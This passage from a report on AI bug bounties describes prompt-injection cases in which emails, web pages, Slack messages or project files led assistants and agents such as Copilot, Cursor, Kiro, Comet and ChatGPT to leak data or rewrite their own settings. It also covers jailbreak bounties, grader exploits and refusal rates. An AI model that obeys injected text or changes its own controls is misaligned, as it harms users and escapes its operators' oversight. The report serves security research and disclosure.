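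In June 2026 Amazon fixed another flaw in Kiro, with a severity score of 8.8. Hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent rewrite the settings for its own helper programs and so run the attacker's commands. The flaw closely resembles the Cursor flaw of the previous summer. For both products, the most reliable safeguard would be to keep these settings where the agent cannot write and have the developer change them by hand. Developers would lose only a little convenience, since few change such settings every day.

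### Leaked developer instructions

A hunter who gets the travel assistant to print its system prompt proves that a user can override the developer's instructions, but the leak may not harm anyone. If the prompt contains only instructions to be polite and stick to travel, a competitor would learn little from it, and no customer would lose anything.

A system prompt leak matters more if the prompt contains something that should not be there, such as a password for another service or a customer's details. The main mistake is then the developer's, because any text in the model's input may turn up in its output, so a secret in the system prompt is at risk from the first day. Similarly, if other customers' bookings are protected only by an instruction telling the model not to show them, the booking company needs a permission check in its code, whether or not the prompt has leaked.

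A leaked prompt that contains no secrets can still help an attacker by revealing how the application works. Nastaj (2025), in *From the AI Red Teaming Diary*, describes a paid security test for a bank whose software let people create their own assistants by supplying a name and instructions. The guardrails blocked requests for forbidden content in the instructions but not in the name. A leaked prompt later showed why. The software had put the name into the system prompt, where the model gave it high authority, and had treated the instructions as ordinary user text. The bank's developers had presumably considered the name a harmless label.

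Leaked text can also be valuable in itself. OpenAI accepts reports of output that reveals proprietary information related to its models' reasoning. Under Google's 2023 rules, extracting a system prompt counted only if the prompt held sensitive information.

A practical argument for Google's approach is that developers should assume users can read the prompt, so reading it breaks no security promise. Extraction is also hard to prove, because a model asked for its instructions can generate plausible but false ones, and a bug hunter has no original to compare them with. If the same long text appears word for word in several new conversations, it is probably real, but only the company can be sure.

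This rule would reject useful evidence, though, if applied too strictly. The bank's leaked prompt apparently contained no secrets, but it pointed to a real mistake in how the software assembled the model's input. A bug hunter in that position would do better to report the mistake and attach the prompt as evidence.

### Access through ordinary software

A language model application can also leak a secret without the model being involved. At a logistics company, Nastaj sent a chatbot malformed input and got back an error message containing a client's entire stored record. One such record included a key to a Copilot service. The error-handling code caused the leak, and the fix was to shorten the message and store the key elsewhere. A company that sorts its reports by effect might put this one in the same category as EchoLeak.

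In another of Nastaj's tests, a chatbot displayed the titles of the web pages it had consulted without neutralising any program code in them. An attacker who controlled one of those pages could have taken over a user's account. As in the hotel review attack, outside content entered through retrieval, but here the browser treated it as instructions, so labelling the text more clearly for the model would not have helped.

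In the most serious recent example, described in *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) gained access to several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. They combined a flaw in image-processing software on OpenAI's community forum with a misconfiguration in the system that lets people use one login for several services. The forum software came from another company, Discourse. The login system trusted the forum too much, so controlling the forum let them take control of the accounts.

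Some of these accounts were connected to OpenAI's private code through the coding agent Codex. To prove their access without reading anything sensitive, the finders used an employee's Codex to propose a harmless change to the code, then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first submission and paid $6,500 in September. It said the award covered the flaw on its own side, because its rules excluded testing the forum. The payment is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the whole chain could have done.

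No model mistook data for instructions here, so a count of prompt injections should exclude this case, but the third link of the chain was still present. A stolen account for a plain chatbot would have exposed old conversations, but an account connected to code, email and chat can expose much more. Limiting what an assistant can access reduces the damage from both stolen logins and injections.

The flaw in the forum's image software was an error in how the program handled memory. Nassi and colleagues wrote that applications of early 2025 were more susceptible to injected prompts than to traditional exploits of such errors. One case can't show which kind of weakness is more common, but it is a good reason not to treat injection as the only serious problem in language model applications.

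### Patterns across vendors

The main injection cases have several features in common.

| Product | How the text got in | What the user did | How the harm occurred | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Browser loaded an image | Server-side fix |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Email | Asked an ordinary question | Image, saved file or running code | Server-side fixes |
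| Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | Nothing | Network address lookup | Stricter link filter |
| Google Gemini | Invitation, email or document | Asked about meetings, emails or files | Tools and other apps acted | Confirmations, link checks, classifiers |
| Cursor | Slack message | Let the agent read the channel | Agent changed its own settings | Approval for new settings files |
| Amazon Kiro (August report) | Project file | Opened the project and sent a message | Agent changed settings, which sent data out | Software update |

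In all six rows, the model followed text from someone who had no authority over it. In the Copilot and Agentforce cases, the data then left through something the software did automatically, such as loading an image or looking up an address. An earlier Kiro flaw also used an image. In Cursor and Kiro, the agent could write to settings that determined what the editor would do next. These two patterns probably deserve attention first when designing a similar product, because ordinary code can prevent both.

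Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that a single crafted link could make Rovo, the software company Atlassian's assistant, send out company data. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, and attributes all four attacks to the same underlying flaw. The targets included Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent.

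The official categories make this recurrence hard to see. INCIBE files EchoLeak under command injection, a category much older than language models. NVD's entry for the Cursor flaw lists a form of command injection and the use of functionality from an untrusted source. Someone who searched only for CWE-1427, the category specific to prompt injection, would miss both.

The cases involve several vendors, but they are also not fully independent, because one team found EchoLeak, the Cursor flaw and the three Copilot chains of 2026. Abu writes that after EchoLeak, Cursor was the "obvious next candidate". When a team tries an idea that worked on one product on another, its reports will naturally resemble each other. However, Zenity, Mindgard, and Nassi and colleagues separately found similar failures, so the pattern isn't limited to one team's work.

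These reports don't show how common injection flaws are. The finders chose well-known products and published only the attacks that worked, so six successful attacks might come from tests of six products or six hundred. Several of the finders also sell protection against injection, so publishing a dramatic success helps them advertise.

The lack of known victims is also hard to interpret. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak affected no customers is some evidence, because the company can search its own server logs. Customers would have found it much harder to check, because the attack required no click and left the email out of the answer's sources.

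## What reports show about bypassed content safeguards

Google and OpenAI exclude most jailbreaks from their standing programmes. Public evidence about jailbreaks comes mainly from special bounties, in which a company challenges hunters to defeat one safeguard, usually before a deadline. These tend to concern weapons or cyberattacks. Anthropic has published the most about its own bounties, including how many people tried and for how long.

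### The design of a jailbreak bounty

The company invites hunters, gives them a fixed list of forbidden questions, and pays them according to how many their jailbreak gets the model to answer. Few hunters can tell whether an answer about a nerve agent is correct, so a grader, usually another language model, decides which answers count.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bug bounty that tested two of Anthropic's filters. One filter checks what the user types, and the other checks the answer as the model produces it. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

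Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to its bug bounty programme. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to find a jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One report could earn up to $15,000. Anthropic described the safeguard's architecture to participants, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which of its answers had passed.

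The grader compared each answer with a list of key points that Anthropic had taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half of that model's average.

Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the hunters spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites a more cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours", near the low end of that range. The estimate relies partly on self-reported hours, so it may still be too high.

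### How the definition of success changes the result

The hunters submitted 113 reports. Whether they defeated the safeguard depends on the definition of success.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| One question, half the unguarded model's detail | Over 30 reports for the easiest question, four for the hardest |
| More than six questions in one report, half the detail | Nine reports |
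| All ten questions in one report, half the detail | No report |
| All ten questions in one report, similar detail | No report; none answered more than five |
| All ten questions across one hunter's reports, similar detail | No hunter; the best answered six |

Anthropic's main claim, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, is correct for the last three rows. Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps in the protection.

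Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by describing the person they worry about most, a non-expert who wants to make a weapon. This person would need detailed help with nearly every step and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They illustrate the point with a process of many steps, in which the attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If every step required a detailed answer and the steps were independent, the chance of completing ten steps would be

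$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

This argument is good for lone novices but weaker for other attackers. Someone who fails at the seventh step can try a different jailbreak or look in a textbook, and an expert may need help with only one step. Together, the hunters also got all ten questions answered at half the detail, with four successful reports even for the hardest question. A group that shared its methods might have done the same.

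The word "universal" has no fixed threshold either. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a field, but Anthropic's follow-up paper a year later attributes to them a definition requiring only a majority. Under the looser definition, and if the standard were half the detail, all nine reports in the second row would be universal jailbreaks.

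Some of those successes may not have been much use to an attacker. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly relied on exploiting the grader. Hunters made a question so innocent that the answer was no longer dangerous, or got very long answers that earned points for their length. When Anthropic ran a random tenth of the hunters' queries on a model without any safeguards, most failed anyway, and only about 16% produced an answer that passed. Safety training alone reduced this to 14%, and adding both filters reduced it to 0.5%.

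The payment rule could also have kept stronger attacks out of the reports. Hunters earned their money once the answers had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to keep working toward a full match. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger incentives might have produced better attacks.

One report appeared to answer all ten questions. The software had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output filter detected harmful content. Anthropic attributed the result to this error rather than to the filters. That is fair in a study of filters, but a user of a real product with the same error would still have received the text. A software setting similarly surprised the judges at the OLMo event.

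### The public demonstration of February 2025

Anthropic then opened a version of the safeguard to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic also gives 339 as the number who passed the first question. If both figures are right, the participant count probably leaves out everyone who failed the first question.

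Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team of two) did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. The number of winners is therefore one, two or four, depending on how much a participant may adjust a jailbreak between questions.

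If the demonstration had ended after five days, it would have been another bounty without a winner. Participants had put in roughly 2,600 hours by then, assuming they spread their effort evenly over the week. Anthropic had announced cash prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, which may have attracted more skilled participants, but the first success could equally have come from the two extra days of work. Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

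Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In a live product, it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the filters and fix weaknesses as it found them.

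The grader made mistakes, mainly by refusing to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected rerun would have changed 0.26% of the grader's decisions. Anthropic regraded the work of the two people who reached the last question, so these errors probably didn't change the list of winners.

### Later versions of the safeguard

In May 2025 Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty, on an updated safeguard for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. The bounty closed on 18 May, and four days later its participants moved to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4.

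*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares bounty results for four versions of the safeguard. Maximum rewards ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. The paper classes a report as high-risk if its jailbreak gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail that the unguarded model gives.

| Version | Hunters' queries | High-risk reports | Per thousand queries | Production traffic refused |
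|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe of the model's internal state, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The first version was weak because each filter checked only its own part of the conversation, and an answer could seem harmless without the question. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work by the hunters' own estimates. In the second version, one filter checked the answer together with the question. Hunters found one jailbreak that got answers to every question, and it took 100 hours. Like the repairs that work against injected instructions, this one gives a single component the information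 needed for the decision.

Some of the successful attacks also made the model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A novice who received such answers couldn't know which ones to trust. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that hunters could find others that reduce accuracy less.

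The differences between the later versions are too small to rank them. If the fourth version had been as weak as the third, hunters would have found about 1.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. There is better evidence that the filters improved after the first version, because the three later versions together had 8 high-risk reports in 993,000 queries, less than half the first version's rate.

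Even this comparison is imperfect, because the bounties changed along with the filters. For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave hunters practice questions with the grading criteria, and cut the rewards for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions. The practice questions should have made successful reports more likely. The lower rewards could have discouraged hunters from submitting a jailbreak that answered six questions, which would still have counted as high-risk. The versions were also used with different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think the filters matter more than the model.

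Participants in the bounty for the third version found no jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with a level of detail similar to the unguarded model's. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, but it is some of the best evidence available on how far to trust a bounty that nobody wins.

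### The cost in refused requests

A safeguard that refused every request would pass any jailbreak bounty. The version in Anthropic's private bounty would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, a rate that Sharma and colleagues call impractical.

An improved version of the safeguard, built for chemical weapons questions, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked more than 95% of a set of machine-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The hunters in the private bounty never tested this version, so their thousands of hours of attacks don't show how well it would resist attack by people.

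By January 2026 the refusal rate had fallen to 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the starting point is 0.38%. But the 0.38% figure comes from about 19 extra refusals and was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues measured a rate of 0.073% for their implementation of the two-filter design, and 0.05% is about a third lower than that.

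The 0.05% includes every query the filter would have refused, and some of those may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so the rate for harmless queries can only be lower. On a million queries, the three rates (44%, 0.38% and 0.05%) correspond to 440,000, 3,800 and 500 refusals. An average can also hide frequent refusals for a few people. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for chemistry questions, so a chemistry student would probably be refused far more often than a customer of the travel assistant.

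### Claude Fable 5 and the cybersecurity bounties

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it applied similar safeguards to hacking requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* gives Anthropic's figures for two bounties. Participants in the public bounty made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks. The private bounty received 2,000 submissions and produced no jailbreaks.

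The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got further. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, they could get the model to use tools to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but not to complete a long one. The institute warned that these times don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Even so, its result makes the bounty's thousand hours look less reassuring.

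Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had gotten it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and reported that many of them could find the same vulnerabilities and that all of them could write the same code. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says the severity of the bypass is still contested.

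Anthropic's argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak unlocks requests that the filter blocks only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic put the Amazon finding in the minor category. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model.

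The model returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also made the model refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Refusals were already a complaint at launch, although Anthropic said the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, that figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the weapons filters, because one session can contain hundreds of queries.

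Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak counts as informational regardless of the other three. The scale handles some cases better than the word "universal" does. Reviewers can raise a rating if a narrow jailbreak reveals one very dangerous flaw, which partly answers Willison's objection.

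Severity on this scale also depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find it, but would score zero today. By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would score zero if Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. This seems a sensible way to measure added risk, but Anthropic published the scale only after its dispute with the government over the Amazon finding.

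For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak. Critical is the top level of the scale, so this does not rule out high-severity jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also says that users of its coding tool can expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cyber safeguards. This is partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, so some of what the Amazon researchers did to Fable 5 would no longer count as a jailbreak.

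Since July, Anthropic has also accepted reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through a HackerOne programme.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological questions. The terms changed from one model to the next.

| Model | Challenge | Top reward | Testing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten questions | $25,000 | 2025 |
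| GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000 | From 16 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app | One prompt, five questions, without triggering moderation | $25,000, later $50,000 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | One prompt that defeats OpenAI's biosafety challenge | $50,000 | From July 2026, ongoing |

In its first two bounties, for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. An attacker doesn't need one prompt that works for every question. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) no longer lists this prize, though OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success.

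Halving the number of questions makes the challenge easier if the questions are equally hard. A prompt that works on each question 90% of the time would get through five in a single pass 59% of the time, compared with 35% for ten. The ban on triggering moderation makes the challenge harder, because a jailbreak fails if OpenAI's monitoring detects it, even if the model answers every question. A claim that nobody won would therefore mean something different for each model.

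OpenAI has made no such claim. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward, but it published no winners, participant numbers or hours for the earlier rounds. Hunters must sign a confidentiality agreement, so they can't freely share these details. We can't infer the results from the higher reward either. OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had won and it wanted stronger hunters, or because the newer models are more capable and a jailbreak would do more harm.

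There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but they don't apply to the number of people who tried to find one or the number of questions they got past the safeguards. Anthropic has published both numbers for its own bounties.

### Mozilla's jailbreak catalogue

0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, pays for jailbreaks and prompt injections in many companies' models. It publishes individual disclosures and a ranking of bounty hunters, but not the total number of submissions. Its most useful figures come from testing new models against the jailbreaks it has already collected. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

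The drop is large, but Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say how often a jailbreak had to work to count. The Fable 5 test also stopped early because Anthropic withdrew the model, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. A catalogue of old jailbreaks mainly measures resistance to known methods. Companies can train their models against these methods, particularly when a programme like 0DIN reports the jailbreaks to them.

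Hall attributes the withdrawal of Fable 5 to a jailbreak that a well-known hunter had published online, whereas Anthropic and CNAS attribute it to the Amazon researchers. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic's reply to a researcher who had published examples of bypassing Fable 5. Anthropic said that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't disable the separate safeguards, and that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers. The second claim is plausible because Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to the older Opus 4.8. A hunter who doesn't check which model answered could mistake a jailbreak of Opus 4.8 for one of Fable 5. Hall doesn't say whether 0DIN checked this for its eleven.

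### What a bounty without a winner shows

When a bounty ends without a winner, the people who took part failed to meet its definition of success in the time they had. This is much better evidence than no reports from a programme that excludes jailbreaks, because the hunters were trying to find them and the company knows roughly how hard they tried. For Anthropic's first bounty, it is reasonable to conclude that a casual user was very unlikely to find a universal jailbreak by accident.

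The result is weaker evidence about more skilled attackers. The experts who defeated the third version of Anthropic's filters had automated tools, and they succeeded where the bounty's hunters had failed with more than half a million queries. Such tools are becoming cheaper and better, so a group that couldn't have repeated the experts' work in 2025 may be able to now.

The length of testing also matters, as the sixth day of the public demonstration showed. A company has to end a bounty at some point, or at least publish its figures, but an attacker can keep trying for as long as the product exists.

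Low pay probably also limited the effort. Anthropic's private bounty paid $95,000 for about 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour, and most of those hours went unpaid. An experienced hunter might reasonably look for an injection in Gmail instead, where a single report might earn $20,000. Someone who wants a weapon has a different motive and wouldn't be deterred by the low pay.

Bounty hunters had advantages that real attackers lack. They received information about the safeguard and feedback on their answers, and nobody banned them for setting off the filters hundreds of times. A real product with active monitoring may therefore be harder for an attacker of ordinary skill to break than the bounty version. A well-funded group could get around some of these obstacles by using many accounts and hiring a chemist to check the answers.

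## What happens to a report after acceptance

After accepting the hotel review report, the booking company has to stop the travel assistant from emailing itineraries to strangers. It could ask for the model to be retrained, add a filter, or remove the assistant's permission to send email. Any of these would probably stop the hunter's review from working, and the company could then close the report. But its customers' safety depends on whether the fix also works when another attacker words a review differently.

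### Three repairs for the travel assistant

| Repair | What it stops | How staff can retest it | How the flaw can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Many injected instructions some of the time, including some new wordings | Hundreds of attempts with new wordings, each in a new conversation | An unusual wording, or a later model that has lost the effect of the training |
| Add a filter | Reviews that resemble the attacks the filter has learned | New wordings, plus harmless reviews to count false alarms | A wording the filter misses, or text from a source it doesn't check |
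| Remove the permission | Every email from the assistant, whatever the model's output | Request an email directly through the code and check that the mail service refuses | A new feature that restores the permission or sends data out another way |

The booking company can add a filter on its own, but its supplier would have to do the retraining and has many other customers to consider. Removing the assistant's permission to send email is the most reliable repair, and staff can test it without running the model. However, the assistant could then no longer send email for customers either. The model would still follow injected text, so a hostile review could make it recommend a fake hotel.

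Retraining and filters take far more work to retest. Before the repair, the attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%. Suppose a new filter cuts the rate to 5%. If staff make ten attempts, all ten will fail 60% of the time, and the flaw will seem to have gone. More generally, if $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

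This is 26% after ten failures, 7% after forty and 1% after 299.

These limits apply only to the wording that staff tested. A filter might block the hunter's review every time but miss a paraphrase of it, so staff should retest with variants that were kept out of the filter's training. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, warn that a flaw can also come back when a company releases a new version of its model. They propose that companies save the examples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically. This would catch old attacks that start working again, but not new ones.

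### What "resolved" means

According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved flaw should no longer be reproducible. If someone bypasses the fix, the hunter has to file a new report that refers to the old one, so the old report can stay "resolved" while customers are still at risk.

A company can pay the original hunter to retest a repair. HackerOne suggests a fee of $50 to $500, and the hunter states on its form whether they can reproduce the reported flaw. An honest "no" may mean only that one example has stopped working, since a hunter paid $50 has little reason to spend a day trying variants.

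Payment doesn't prove that a company fixed the problem either. Under its *HackerOne Process*, the software company GitLab may pay an approved award after 30 days, before anyone has confirmed a fix. Companies can also close a report as "informative", which often means they accept the risk and don't plan a repair.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, shows how hard it can be to tell when a flaw is gone. Comet's built-in assistant can act on websites where the user is logged in. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe how a comment on a public web page could make the assistant take over the user's Perplexity account when the user asked for a summary of the page. The assistant treated the comment as a request from the user, and it could read a login code in the user's email.

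Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. They reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later, but a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and a week later Brave published the details. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again. Among other things, Brave recommended keeping the assistant's powers separate from ordinary browsing, which would work however an attacker worded the comment, since summarising a page doesn't require access to email.

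OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. The security company Radware found that a hostile email could make ChatGPT send out data from a connected Gmail account, and named the flaw ShadowLeak. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) dates the report to 18 June 2025 and the fix to early August. Radware made the flaw public in *ShadowLeak* (2025) in September, and reported a variant through Bugcrowd the same month. OpenAI fixed the variant on 16 December, according to SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*.

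OpenAI's guardrail prevented ChatGPT from adding data to a web address supplied by an attacker. The variant got data out without changing any address, so the guardrail did not apply. Radware's *ZombieAgent* (2026) calls the guardrails of AI companies largely "rule-based and reactive". Radware sells protection against such attacks, but the description fits this repair, which blocked one way of getting data out and left the model able to follow instructions in the email.

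The variant could also write an attacker's rules into ChatGPT's long-term memory, where they would affect later conversations. A new filter that blocked hostile emails would not delete rules already stored, so a complete repair would also include searching users' stored memories for those rules and deleting them. Retesting the original email would not cover this step.

These two cases, like the later attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, show that repaired flaws can return in a new form. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because people are more likely to write about a repair that failed than one that worked.

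### Faster repairs and a growing backlog

Many accepted reports remain unresolved. HackerOne (2026) states that the number of open valid reports on its platform increased by 131% from 2024 to 2026, while the average resolution time fell from 135 days to 62. These figures cover all kinds of software, not just AI. Companies also resolved critical flaws 61% faster, but the number still open rose by 123%.

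Both trends can occur together because the average resolution time includes only resolved reports. If a company receives ten reports, resolves the eight easiest in 30 days each and leaves the other two, its average is 30 days however long those two stay open. Incoming reports have also increased quickly, and some of the growth in the backlog may come from more companies using the platform.

The average for language model applications could hide a similar split. If companies quickly add missing permission checks but leave open the flaws that need retraining, their average resolution time will be a poor measure of how long the second kind stays open.

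### Who decides whether to publish

Even after a repair, outsiders may never see the report. Under HackerOne's default setting, either the hunter or the company can ask to publish a closed report. If the company doesn't respond, a resolved report becomes public after 30 days. Reports closed for other reasons, such as duplicates, stay private unless both sides agree.

HackerOne's *Disclosure & Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes stricter settings that companies can choose. Under one, every report stays private if the company says nothing. Another, available only to private programmes, rules out publication. A company that agrees to publish can still choose to release only a summary and a timeline, without the attachments and comments that would let others check the evidence.

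Bugcrowd requires the company's permission to publish any submission, including one that the company rejected. If a programme has no clear policy, hunters have to assume that they can't publish. They also may not reveal that a private programme exists. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a company rejected reports of real flaws, or know how many programmes are missing from their data. In OpenAI's biology bounty, the confidentiality agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so participants must keep failed attempts secret as well as successful ones.

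A hunter on HackerOne can choose to publish despite a company's restrictions, but should say so at the start, and the company then no longer has to pay a bounty. Losing the bounty is serious for someone who lives on bounties, but a security company that wants publicity may not mind. This could be one reason why so many detailed accounts of injection attacks come from security companies.

Some researchers set a deadline for publishing instead of waiting for the company's consent. Cattell and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, told OpenAI privately in 2023, and published after 90 days. A deadline pushes the company to finish its repair, but the repair may not be ready in time if the company needs longer to retrain a model.

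Publication rules can also distort which flaws outsiders see. Suppose a company accepts 60 reports of flaws in its ordinary code and 40 of flaws in its model. It resolves 50 of the code reports and 10 of the model reports, then publishes half of each resolved group, so outsiders see 25 code flaws and 5 model flaws. Model flaws made up 40% of the accepted reports but only 17% of the published ones, although the company treated all resolved reports alike.

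### When a hosted flaw gets a CVE number

Researchers who want to count flaws often start with CVE numbers, the public identifiers for software flaws. The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* allows software suppliers, service providers and bug bounty platforms to assign them. Customers who install software can use a CVE record to find out which versions they need to replace. Customers of a hosted service like the travel assistant have nothing to replace, because the company repairs the flaw on its own servers. They usually can't see which version they are using, and after the repair nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw.

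The CVE rules encourage assigning a number to any flaw that could cause significant harm, even if customers don't have to do anything, but they leave the assigning organisation some discretion. Microsoft (2024) adopted this practice for its cloud services, which is why EchoLeak has a CVE number, and tags such records "exclusively-hosted-service". Google's cloud division assigns numbers to critical flaws that need no action from customers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

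Amazon assigned one to a flaw in Kiro Web, the hosted version of its coding tool, in which text repeated by the agent could run an attacker's commands. The record is in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's incident response centre. It names several models with which the flaw occurred, which is useful because a flaw in an application can depend on which model the customer selects.

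OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws on its own servers, and it excludes jailbreaks and false answers altogether (OpenAI, 2025). A flaw like ZombieAgent would therefore normally get no number, though it resembled EchoLeak in method and harm. Someone who compared Copilot and ChatGPT by their CVE records could conclude that Copilot had more flaws, when the difference might come entirely from the companies' policies.

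A CVE number also doesn't make the underlying report public. A hunter reported a prompt injection flaw in GitLab's software through its HackerOne bounty. According to the public record, an attacker could use the flaw to get the contents of a private issue (an entry in a project's task tracker). However, CIRCL marks the links to the HackerOne report and GitLab's discussion as requiring permission, so outsiders can count this flaw but can't find out how reliably the attack worked or how the hunter tested it.

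Companies may soon have clearer guidance on when AI flaws should get CVE numbers. A working group has drafted a playbook, according to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the system. The group emphasised that most of the issues arise in applications rather than in models. The playbook would help with cases like the hotel review, but jailbreaks might still lack a public identifier.

### Proposals for shared records

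Cattell and colleagues propose a separate process for AI flaws, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. A company would first publish a detailed description of its system's purpose and known limits. A flaw would be any unexpected behaviour outside that description, so the process could cover biased answers as well as stolen data. Hunters would submit examples of inputs and outputs, and the company would check them against the description. If it rejected a report, the hunter could appeal to an independent panel.

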